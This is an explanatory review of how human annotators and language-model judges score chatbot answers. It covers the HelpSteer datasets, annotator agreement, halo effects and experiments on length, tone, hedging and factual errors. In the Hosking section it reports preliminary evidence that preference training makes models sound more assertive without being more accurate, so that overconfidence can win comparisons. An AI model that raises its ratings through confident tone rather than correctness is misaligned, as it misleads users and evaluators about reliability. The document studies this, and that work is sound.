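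Cui and colleagues tested whether separate scores are worth collecting. They trained reward models, which learn to score answers the way a judge would, and measured how often these predicted people's choices between two answers. A reward model trained on the average of GPT-4's four attribute scores was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for one trained on a single overall score. The gap was larger on a set of comparisons between answers to factual questions, where the first model was right 65.2% of the time and the second 62.0%. But GPT-4 had seen four answers side by side when it scored the attributes and only one at a time when it gave overall scores, so Cui and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from this difference or from separating the attributes.

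The second NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has fewer answers than the first but more annotators per answer. Over 95% of its prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online. It leaves out code and languages other than English, which the annotators were not expected to know. Each prompt has two answers, mostly from several generations of NVIDIA models. At least three annotators scored every answer, and two more joined if the first three were more than 2 points apart on helpfulness. Annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, to make the scores easier to compare. The final version contains 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

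### What "correctness" and "coherence" cover

The correctness attribute in HelpSteer2 is named "Correctness/Completeness" in the guidelines. To score 4, an answer must contain no false or misleading information, leave out no necessary details and, if the user asked for a task, complete it. An answer that scores 3 is missing a small amount of information but still "contains no misleading information or hallucinations". An answer that mixes true and false information scores 2, one that is mostly wrong or incomplete scores 1, and one that is entirely wrong or does not attempt the task scores 0.

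Under these rules, an answer with a false statement should get at most 2, and only completeness separates a 3 from a 4. Correctness is therefore broader than factuality. In the earlier example of the egg at 2,000 metres, the remark that yolk begins to thicken at about 65 °C is true but would score low on correctness because it leaves out the cooking time.

Annotators could also tick boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information and failure to challenge a false premise in the prompt. These boxes could help distinguish false answers from incomplete ones, but the published statistics cover only the five scores. Annotators could mark themselves "not confident" when they could not verify key information.

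Coherence, or "Coherence/Clarity", measures whether an answer is self-consistent, easy to follow and free of repetition. Contradictions, confusing statements and run-on sentences lower the score. HelpSteer2 has no scale for fluency, so poor grammar counts only if it makes the answer unclear.

The guidelines include sample ratings that score the attributes separately. In one example, the user asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema, and one answer blames the condition on a tainted soul. That answer scores 0 for correctness, 1 for helpfulness and 3 for coherence. In another example, the user asks for a yes or no. The answer "No" scores 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning scores the same for correctness but 3 for helpfulness.

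UltraFeedback's categories overlap too. Cui and colleagues describe a helpful answer as useful and correct, so helpfulness includes truthfulness. They describe a truthful answer as one that does not contradict itself, so truthfulness also includes coherence.

### How far annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

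The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, which is the level one would get by shuffling each annotator's scores among the answers. It squares the disagreements, so a difference of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of 1.

| Attribute in HelpSteer2 | Mean score (0–4) | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, final dataset | Correlation with helpfulness | Same correlation in HelpSteer |
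|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 0.47 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Some of the improvement in agreement from the first ratings to the final dataset came from clearer instructions. For example, the researchers settled whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account. The rest came from selecting which ratings to keep. For each answer, the researchers kept only the three sets of ratings that agreed best. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of the remaining samples, whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. In all, they excluded about half of the ratings. The final kappas therefore measure agreement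 only among the ratings that were kept, and two people rating a new answer would probably agree less.

Kappa for coherence may be low because the scores vary little, rather than because annotators were careless. Suppose two annotators differ by one point on a fifth of the answers and agree on the rest, so their average squared disagreement is 0.2. Kappa is one minus the ratio of this figure to the average squared disagreement after the scores are shuffled. Helpfulness scores are widely spread, so shuffling them would give about 3.2, and kappa would be 1 − 0.2 / 3.2, or 0.94. Coherence scores are mostly 3s and 4s, so shuffling them would give only about 0.8, and kappa would be 1 − 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.75.

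Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found further evidence that HelpSteer2 scores are bunched together. They compared model judges' scores with the human scores on a sample of the data. A predictor that gave fixed scores without reading the answer matched the human score exactly 60.0% of the time. Only one of the seven judge set-ups in their main comparison did better, at 63.1%, and the lowest matched 39.2%. A judge that is reported to match human ratings 55% of the time may therefore do worse than a constant guess.

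### Two readings of the 0.94

Correctness and helpfulness correlate almost perfectly in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to nearly all the answers being coherent, which made helpfulness depend more on whether they were factually right. If that is the reason, a judge who picks the more helpful of two answers will usually pick the more accurate one. But the annotators may also have failed to rate the two qualities separately, in which case both scores largely reflect the same overall impression.

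Under the guidelines, failing to do what the user asked or leaving out something the user needs lowers an answer's ratings for both correctness and helpfulness, so some overlap is inevitable. The two ratings could therefore have a correlation of 0.94 even if false statements were rare and the answers differed mostly in how complete they were.

In the original HelpSteer ratings, correctness also seems to have worked as a broad measure of quality. Its correlation with helpfulness was 0.8525, which, when squared, means that correctness alone could predict 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness. Using correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together, Wang and colleagues predicted 73.0%. The other three attributes added only 0.3 percentage points, although coherence on its own correlated with helpfulness at 0.63. An incoherent answer is harder to use even if every statement in it is true,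 so coherence should have added more. Annotators had probably already marked incoherent answers down for correctness.

A further check uses the kappas. When three annotators' scores are averaged, some of their individual errors cancel out, and the reliability of the average is approximately

3 × kappa / (1 + 2 × kappa) = 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If errors on the two attributes were independent, the averaged scores could correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation is slightly higher. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the two scores are not independent measurements, and that annotators who overrated an answer on one attribute tended to overrate it on the other. They may have missed a false claim, which would raise both scores, or a good overall impression of the answer may have raised every score.

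Psychologists call the second possibility the halo effect and have documented it in human ratings since 1920. Rao and Callison-Burch cite it as a reason to have judges score one criterion at a time. HelpSteer2's annotators scored all the attributes of an answer together.

Evidence from another dataset suggests that people separate attributes to some extent. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models. After each conversation, participants scored the answer they liked best on seven attributes, including whether it was "factual and informative". Models with high average scores on one attribute tended to score highly on the others, which is consistent with a halo effect. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, although the relationship was weak.

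However, Chen and colleagues found differences between attributes. Participants who said they cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that other participants had scored highly on it. This remained true after the researchers removed the general quality that the seven attributes shared. The effect disappeared when they matched participants' priorities with models' scores on a different attribute.

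Factors other than factuality could explain why the correlation rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer had one annotator per answer, while HelpSteer2 averages the ratings of three, which reduces noise and raises correlations. HelpSteer2 also leaves out answers whose helpfulness was disputed, has more varied scores, and consists of everyday chat instead of tasks with long reference texts.

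The 0.94 figure shows that annotators found answers helpful when they were both correct and complete, but not how much their helpfulness ratings depended on whether the answers were true. To find out, researchers could have one group score only whether the statements are true and another score only helpfulness, so that no one's overall impression of an answer could affect both scores.

### Why coherence and verbosity correlate weakly with helpfulness

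HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.50 between coherence and helpfulness is weak evidence that coherence matters much less than correctness, because a correlation depends on how much the scores vary. If every answer scored 4 for coherence, the scores could not predict helpfulness, however much readers dislike muddled answers. HelpSteer2 is close to this case, with a mean coherence score of 3.64 out of 4.

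The size of the effect is easier to see in points. The average difference in helpfulness that goes with a one-point difference in coherence is

correlation × (standard deviation of helpfulness / standard deviation of coherence)

- HelpSteer: 0.635 × 0.979 / 0.770 = 0.81 points
- HelpSteer2: 0.498 × 1.270 / 0.649 = 0.97 points

Although the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, a one-point drop in coherence went with a larger drop in helpfulness than before. In HelpSteer2, a one-point drop in correctness went with a drop of 0.94 points in helpfulness, about the same as for coherence. Incoherent answers are often incorrect too, so these figures do not isolate the effect of coherence. But they do show that the correlation is low largely because few answers were incoherent. In win rates, likewise, coherence will seldom decide a comparison between two modern models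 that both write clearly, but a model that began to contradict itself could still lose many comparisons.

The correlation of 0.06 for verbosity needs a different explanation, because verbosity scores are well spread. Answers may be most helpful at a moderate length and less helpful when they are shorter or longer. An ordinary correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so it would not reflect this pattern. The number of characters in an answer also correlates with helpfulness at only 0.08.

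Less closely supervised raters seem to reward length more. In PRISM, where participants had no detailed rating guidelines, an answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on a scale of 1 to 100, with other measured features held constant. Chen and colleagues found that length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature they measured.

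### From ratings to choices

HelpSteer2's annotators also chose between answers, which is the data a win rate needs. After scoring the two answers to a prompt, they said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote down why. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published these choices and reported a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. The correlation is high partly because the annotators had just scored both answers and made choices consistent with those scores.

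When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. As with model judges, direct comparison revealed differences that the coarser scores did not show.

The researchers told annotators to choose "slightly better" only when the two answers were equal in instruction following and correctness, and differed in clarity, formatting or personal taste. Annotators who saw no difference were to prefer the shorter answer. Slight preferences made up 33.3% of all pairs, or 43% of the pairs with a winner. If annotators followed these instructions, a large share of the wins in this dataset had nothing to do with accuracy. The share is only approximate, because each published preference is a rounded average of three people's choices, so a "slight" preference can also come from annotators who disagreed.

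The choices also show how much selection can improve agreement. The weighted kappa for the raw preferences was 0.49. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three choices closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three were too far apart. For example, if four annotators gave scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer and positive ones the second, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3. These span 4 points, so the pair would be dropped. This step removed about 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.84. The researchers then removed the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, a further 22%, and kappa rose to 0.88.

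Kappa was certain to rise somewhat after filtering, because the researchers had removed disagreement. Filtering makes sense for training, because a reward model trained on the filtered choices scored 93.7% on a standard test, compared with 92.3% without the main filters. But developers normally keep close and disputed pairs when they calculate a human win rate, so the raw kappa of 0.49 is a better guide to how much annotators would agree in such an evaluation.

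### The reasons annotators gave

Wang and colleagues took 6,618 of the written reasons and asked a language model whether each one discussed a given quality. A single reason could discuss several qualities.

| Quality discussed | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| How informative the answers were | 63.7% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| How well written they were | 38.0% |
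| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Truthfulness | 16.0% |
| Grammar | 1.5% |

Annotators mentioned how informative an answer was four times as often as whether it was truthful. This supports the view that "correctness" in these datasets depends heavily on completeness. Truth may still have mattered in more than the 16% of choices where annotators mentioned it. They had no reason to mention it if both answers were true, and some would have called an answer "accurate" or "correct" without the model classifying this as a comment on truthfulness.

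The reasons also reflect the researchers' instructions, which told annotators to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators who followed these instructions would have given an answer's substance more weight than they might have otherwise, even if they disliked its style. Only 5.9% of the reasons concerned friendliness, persuasiveness and similar matters of style, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the guidance worked. Visitors to a public website who vote for the better of two answers have no such guidance, so their reasons could be quite different.

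The share of reasons that mention coherence also depends heavily on the method of counting. The language model found coherence in 30.3% of them, while searching for words such as "clear", "relevant" and "list" gave 3.5% in the original paper and 66.5% in a recount the following year. PRISM's participants scored, from 1 to 100, how much each attribute had influenced their choice of answer. "Well-written and coherent" averaged 83, the same as "helpful and relevant", and "factual and informative" averaged 79. People readily agree that good writing influenced them when asked about it in a survey, but mention it much less often when they explain a choice in their own words.

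### HelpSteer3-Preference and later use

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 models. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. About 46% of the pairs are on general topics, and the rest cover science and mathematics, computer code, and 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions and experience as software engineers for the code. After filtering similar to the previous dataset's, the weighted kappa was 0.89.

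The instructions changed the order of priorities to helpfulness, correctness, coherence, length and complexity. Helpfulness was also supposed to determine how strong the preference was, so a close match between helpfulness ratings and choices would be a result of the instructions. Annotators could use small grammatical errors only to choose between answers that seemed equal, so their choices contain little information about fluency.

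Specialists mentioned correctness more often, with related words appearing in 62% of the reasons for science questions and 55% of those for code, compared with 49% for general topics. The preferred answers were also longer and more heavily formatted. On general topics they were 9% longer on average and had about 50% more bold text, and on code they were 19% longer. Longer answers may contain more useful information, and the researchers suggest that formatting made answers more attractive on screen. The averages do not show whether the added information or the formatting mattered more.

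HelpSteer3-Preference appears to be the latest dataset in the series and was still in use in late 2026. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares several sources of human preferences for training models. Models improved steadily as researchers spent more on HelpSteer3 data, but models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores ended up worse than before training. Reddit scores depend on humour, visibility and community habits as well as on helpfulness. Human preferences therefore don't necessarily measure helpfulness.

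The answers in the HelpSteer datasets come from models from 2024 or earlier, except for the 5.9% of HelpSteer2's answers that people wrote. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their coherence scores would probably be even closer to the maximum. The correlations may not hold for these models.

### Whole answers and single claims

Every score in these datasets applies to a whole answer, whereas Min and colleagues measured claim precision by splitting answers into separate statements and checking each one against a source. A correctness score of 2 shows that an annotator found a mix of right and wrong information, but not which statements were wrong or how many.

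HelpSteer3's annotators were told to consider how serious the errors were rather than count them. The guidelines give the example of a user who asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. The other names England but gets the date and city right. Annotators should prefer the first because it answers the user's question correctly. By claim precision, the first answer would score one out of three and the second two out of three, so the two measures disagree even though neither the annotator nor the checker has made a mistake.

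It is also unclear how thoroughly annotators checked facts. They were encouraged to search the web, but their written reasons could not include links to their sources, so readers cannot tell whether an annotator looked up a claim or just thought it sounded right. UltraFeedback's truthfulness scores are likewise GPT-4's overall marks rather than the result of checking each statement.

HelpSteer3 also leaves out requests for medical, legal, financial and insurance advice, where a false statement can do particular harm. It drops a pair if any annotator considered both answers invalid, which excludes many cases where both are badly wrong. An ordinary win rate could still count one of those answers as a win.

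For the first two HelpSteer datasets, NVIDIA's researchers used TruthfulQA, whose questions have known answers, to test whether their trained models were factual, rather than relying on the correctness attribute alone.

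## What happens when one property of an answer is changed

The answers that the HelpSteer annotators rated differed in many ways at once, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of a false statement. In experiments that come closer to isolating it, researchers make an answer ruder, shorter, more confident or less true, keep the rest as similar as they can, and measure how much the judgement changes. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and the model judges in them are now several generations old.

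### Which errors lower people's scores

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, began with unaltered answers. Four language models summarised news articles, described products sold on Amazon and answered how-to questions. With the texts that people had written for the same tasks, this gave 900 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error:

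- factual errors
- misrepresentation of the prompt, which the researchers call inconsistency
- self-contradiction
- irrelevance
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format
- bad grammar or spelling
- harmful content
- acting as if the chatbot were a person

A second group never saw this list. They gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

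Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors:

overall score = constant − (w₁ × error₁) − (w₂ × error₂) − … − (w₁₀ × error₁₀)

An error counts as 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if it does not, so each weight w is the number of points that the error takes off the score. The method, called the lasso, shrinks all the weights and sets the smallest to zero. Refusals lowered the score the most, and factual errors and inconsistency lowered it by much less. Four kinds of error, including bad grammar and harmful content, had a weight of zero. Those were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of answers, so the result does not mean that people are indifferent to grammar.

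The low weight for factual errors could mean that people noticed them and did not mind much, or did not notice them. The regression relies on errors marked by other crowdworkers, who agreed less about factual errors than about anything else they marked (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals). Unreliable marks make a weight smaller, even if everyone who spots a false statement penalises it heavily.

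To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers mixed in answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. These answers should have scored badly on relevance but no worse than others on factual accuracy, because the instructions told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators rated the mismatched answer lower in over 97% of cases. They also marked mismatched answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, but did not penalise them for repetition, refusal or format. This is experimental evidence of the halo effect, in which a poor overall impression makes people see factual errors. The same effect may explain HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness.

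Looking for errors also changed people's overall scores. Crowdworkers who had just checked answers against a list of errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores from people who had not seen the list. Those who had not seen the list rated Falcon 40B slightly above MPT 30B (3.79 to 3.76), while those who had checked for errors rated MPT higher (3.77 to 3.66). Annotators had found fewer errors of almost every kind in MPT's answers, though slightly more factual ones. The differences are small, but they suggest that a judge's instructions can decide which of two close models scores higher.

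### How an assertive tone hides errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone. They used hidden instructions to ask the models for cautious or authoritative answers, or for simple or complex language. They added Llama 2 13B Chat to the four models and left out the human-written texts. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, gave overall scores, and rated how assertive and complex each of 1,500 answers was. A change of tone can also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the authors checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the authors each found factual errors.

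| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, although the authors found twice as many errors in those as in cautious answers. The crowdworkers' error rate was more than half the authors' rate for cautious answers, but only about a tenth of it for assertive ones. Inconsistency followed a similar pattern, with crowdworkers reporting it in 2.6% of assertive answers and the authors in 19.3%. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

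The authors' figures are based on about 60 answers per instruction. The 95% margin of error on their 24.6% is about 11 points either way, so even the lower end, 13%, is far above the crowdworkers' 2.2%. For cautious answers the margin is about 9 points, so it is unclear whether crowdworkers missed any errors in them. It is also unclear whether the assertive answers contained more errors than the cautious ones, although the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

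The authors acted as the experts in their own study, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Outside fact-checkers would have set a better standard, but those fact-checkers would have had to reject most of the errors the authors marked to close the gap for assertive answers.

Assertiveness and complexity both correlated with overall quality, at 0.68 and 0.53. Part of the correlation with assertiveness may arise because being good can make an answer sound more assertive. The instruction to be cautious also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal is both unassertive and unhelpful. Comparing answers by instruction gives somewhat better evidence about cause. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than answers written without one, and cautious answers scored lowest.

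These are scores from 1 to 5, not win rates, although annotators saw the answers in pairs. If people generally choose the answer they would score higher, a model could raise its win rate against a baseline by sounding more confident while making just as many mistakes. Hosking and colleagues did not measure this, but they found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained extensively on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. The two models differ in other ways too, so Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that such training raises assertiveness more than quality.

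### Factual errors compared with bad grammar and short answers

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared deliberately flawed answers in pairs. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Some versions contained minor factual errors, such as invented names or wrong numbers. Others contained major ones, such as the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. A third group was factually correct but had the spelling or grammatical mistakes of an English learner. Each kind of answer had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with master's degrees whom the researchers call experts, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1. The table gives Elo ratings for half of the versions.

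| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

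By the Elo formula, the crowdworkers' ratings imply that a correct 100-word answer beats one of the same length with three major errors only about 59% of the time. The experts' ratings imply 83%, and GPT-4's imply 97%. GPT-4, a 2023 model, was therefore much better than the crowdworkers at choosing a correct answer over a badly wrong one.

GPT-4 did less well when the true answer had another flaw. It rated the version with major factual errors above the ungrammatical one, which implies that the false answer would win about 63% of the time. By the experts' ratings, the ungrammatical but true answer would win about 78% of the time. GPT-4, Claude and the crowdworkers also rated a 100-word answer with three minor errors above a correct 50-word answer, while the experts rated the two almost equally. Wu and Aji found cases where GPT-4 pointed out factual errors in a long answer and still chose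 it over a short, correct one. The instructions asked the judges to consider the level of detail, so the longer answers deserved some credit.

The experts' ratings are the least precise, because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Their degrees qualified them as careful readers of English but not as specialists in the subjects of the questions.

To address this, Wu and Aji ask about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately and calculate an Elo rating for each. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, it reversed both of its questionable rankings. The short, correct answer now scored 1158 against 993 for the long one with three minor errors, and the ungrammatical answer scored 1018 against 794 for the one with major errors. GPT-4 could therefore recognise many of the errors but had given them too little weight in its overall verdict. The separation was incomplete, though, because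 grammatical mistakes still lowered a true answer's accuracy rating by 182 points.

Asking the crowdworkers about accuracy separately barely improved their judgments. They gave the short correct answer 963 points for accuracy and the short answer with major errors 955. A separate question about accuracy helps only if the judge can tell which statements are false.

### Tone, length and truth on Arena-Hard

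Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured how such changes affect a win rate. They started with answers to the Arena-Hard prompts from a version of Llama 3 8B that had done best in their tests. For each change, they altered all the answers in the same way and recalculated the score against the usual baseline, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They made the false version by changing one salient fact in each answer by hand. For the other versions, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers with instructions to change only the style.

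The version with a factual error lost 13% of the original score, the shortened version lost 63%, the sarcastic version lost 96%, and the version rewritten with as few different words as possible lost 8%. These losses are relative, so a score of 40% would fall to about 35% with the factual error, 15% with shortening and under 2% with sarcasm.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that model judges put style ahead of factuality, but their factual and stylistic changes differ greatly in size. In their example, an answer of several hundred words explains how to build a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The false version changes only one bullet point, which now recommends formatting the extracted data inconsistently instead of consistently. The sarcastic version mocks the user in nearly every line. An answer with one bad recommendation may still be more useful than the baseline's,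 so a judge could notice the error and reasonably keep its verdict. The amount of error made a large difference in Wu and Aji's ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, one minor error lowered an answer's rating by 67 Elo points, about three lowered it by 276, and three major ones lowered it by 621.

Shortening removed content as well as words. GPT-4o mini had instructions to cut "helpful tips" and delete comments from computer code, and in the chatbot example it dropped several explanations. Dubois and colleagues saw a similar drop in win rate when they asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise answers. Some of this drop is probably a fair penalty for missing information.

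The judge's instructions affected the results too. Feuer and colleagues replaced the standard Arena-Hard instructions with a list of five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The style criterion asked for a "conversational and friendly" tone, so a judge that marked down sarcasm was following its instructions. They also dropped the step in which the judge first writes its own answer. This may have made errors easier to miss, although the step hardly affected the ranking of models in a separate test. However, the judge was also instructed not to favour longer answers, which makes the 63% loss from shortening harder to justify.

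The judge also gave a verdict on each criterion, and Feuer and colleagues compared these verdicts with the overall one across the models they tested. The table shows the average correlation for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
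| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The correlation of 0.999 between models' total scores could mean that style decided the judge's preferences, but it would be just as high if the judge first formed a general preference and then awarded style to the answer it preferred. A further analysis of 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments points towards the second explanation. Correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one shared factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 would mean that the factor fully determined the criterion. Correctness also varied partly on its own. Its definition covered typing errors and obedience to instructions about style, so it did not measure factuality alone. Like the HelpSteer annotators' ratings, the judge's separate verdicts may provide little evidence of its reasons for preferring an answer.

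The judge favored polished answers, but adding references lowered their scores. When Feuer and colleagues added real but only loosely relevant references to another model's answers, its score fell by 49%. Adding references chosen to match the content of GPT-4's answers lowered the score by 48%. GPT-4o mini often described the citations as unnecessary.

### Expressed uncertainty

Careful writers say when they are unsure of a fact, and developers have tried to train models to do the same. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests how such statements, and expressions of confidence, affect judges. GPT-4o inserted common hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", or expressions of confidence into answers, and people checked that the changes did not affect whether the answers were correct. In the pairwise part, exactly one answer in each of the 823 pairs was correct. Five judges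 saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often they chose the correct answer.

| Judge | No added phrases | Hedge in correct answer only | Hedge in wrong answer only | Confident phrase in correct answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 70.4% |
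| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 67.4% |

Every judge penalised hedges, and the weaker judges penalised them most. Judges also penalised confident phrases in the correct answer, which seems to conflict with Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where people liked assertive answers. But some of the phrases were awkward, such as the statement that five seconds "is very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds. The judges may have been penalising the wording, and they might rate an answer that is assertive throughout differently.

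Hedges can lower a win rate by much more than they lower a judge's accuracy. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 58.6% to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. The same judge's accuracy on the discriminative pairs had dropped by only 16.5 points. The likely reason is that in an ordinary comparison both answers are often right, or both wrong, so a hedge can be the most noticeable difference between them.

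Penalising a hedge is sometimes reasonable, because when two answers are equally correct, a reader may sensibly prefer the one without needless doubt. But if the model is unsure, the hedge gives the reader a reason to check the answer, and a judge who marks it down rewards overconfidence. The experiment does not distinguish these cases, because the researchers added hedges regardless of how sure the model was.

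Human judges in the same study were almost unaffected. They marked single answers as right or wrong and were correct 87.3% of the time with confident phrases, 87.3% with no added phrases and 87.0% with hedges. But they had a reference answer, while Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to look up the facts themselves. The two results suggest that tone misleads people mainly when they do not already know the answer, which is usually the case when someone chooses between two chatbot replies.

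A reference answer did not keep every model judge from penalizing hedges. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers without hedges but only 73.7% with them. GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance rate rose slightly with hedges, from 86.5% to 88.5%, so not all strong judges had this problem, even in 2024.

### Newer judges

Studies from 2026 suggest that model judges have become less sensitive to some surface features, but many still overlook changes in substance. These studies use tasks other than Arena-Hard, so the losses of 13%, 63% and 96% still apply only to GPT-4o mini in 2024.

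The clearest improvement is in length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that the bias towards longer answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, but warns that this result comes from a single set of instructions and one measure of length bias. Three of the five judges in Soumik's test still favoured longer answers. Some newer judges are also good at hard cases. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.875 with the answer key, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.467.

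In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges keep their verdict when an edit is cosmetic and change it when an edit alters what the text claims, as a good judge should. Seven judges, some of which reason before answering, assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence allowed. The researchers then made one small edit to each claim, for example changing "may improve" to "improves". Three people independently confirmed which edits made a claim stronger than the evidence supported.

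| Edit | How often judges changed their verdict |
|---|---|
| *Edits that should change the verdict* | |
| Widening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another field | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions under which it holds | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |
| *Edits that should not* | |
| Changing the order of clauses | 8.4% |
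| Making the wording more or less formal | 5.3% |
| Changing the format | 2.9% |

The judges mostly ignored cosmetic edits, but they also missed most of the edits that mattered, especially those that made a claim sound more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, responding to 56% of the edits that mattered, and Llama 4 Scout responded to 9%. Most of the seven judges are small or medium-sized models, so a stronger one might do better. The rates also depend on a cut-off that Chen and colleagues set for each judge so that it would ignore at least 90% of cosmetic edits.

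The 2024 judges reacted to hedges that had no bearing on whether an answer was correct. The newer judges mostly failed to react when losing a hedge turned a justified claim into an unjustified one. The tasks are too different to show whether judges in general have become less sensitive to hedges, but in both cases the judges' reactions were a poor guide to whether the level of confidence was justified.

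Chen and colleagues also found that a simple program could predict 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench from surface features, such as length, punctuation and the number of hedging words. A judge can therefore agree with those voters fairly often without assessing whether an answer is true. This does not prove that the voters ignored content, because better answers may tend to be longer and better formatted.

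Giving a judge more information does not necessarily help. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote 600 research ideas in 15 versions. Some versions were grandiose or overconfident, and others had their substance removed or their logic broken. Judges scored every version three times, once without other material, once with literature from the same field, and once with the titles and abstracts of 50 papers retrieved for that idea. The study measured, among other things, how often a plainly written, sound idea scored higher than a weak one written persuasively.

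| Judge | No literature | Retrieved literature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 25% |

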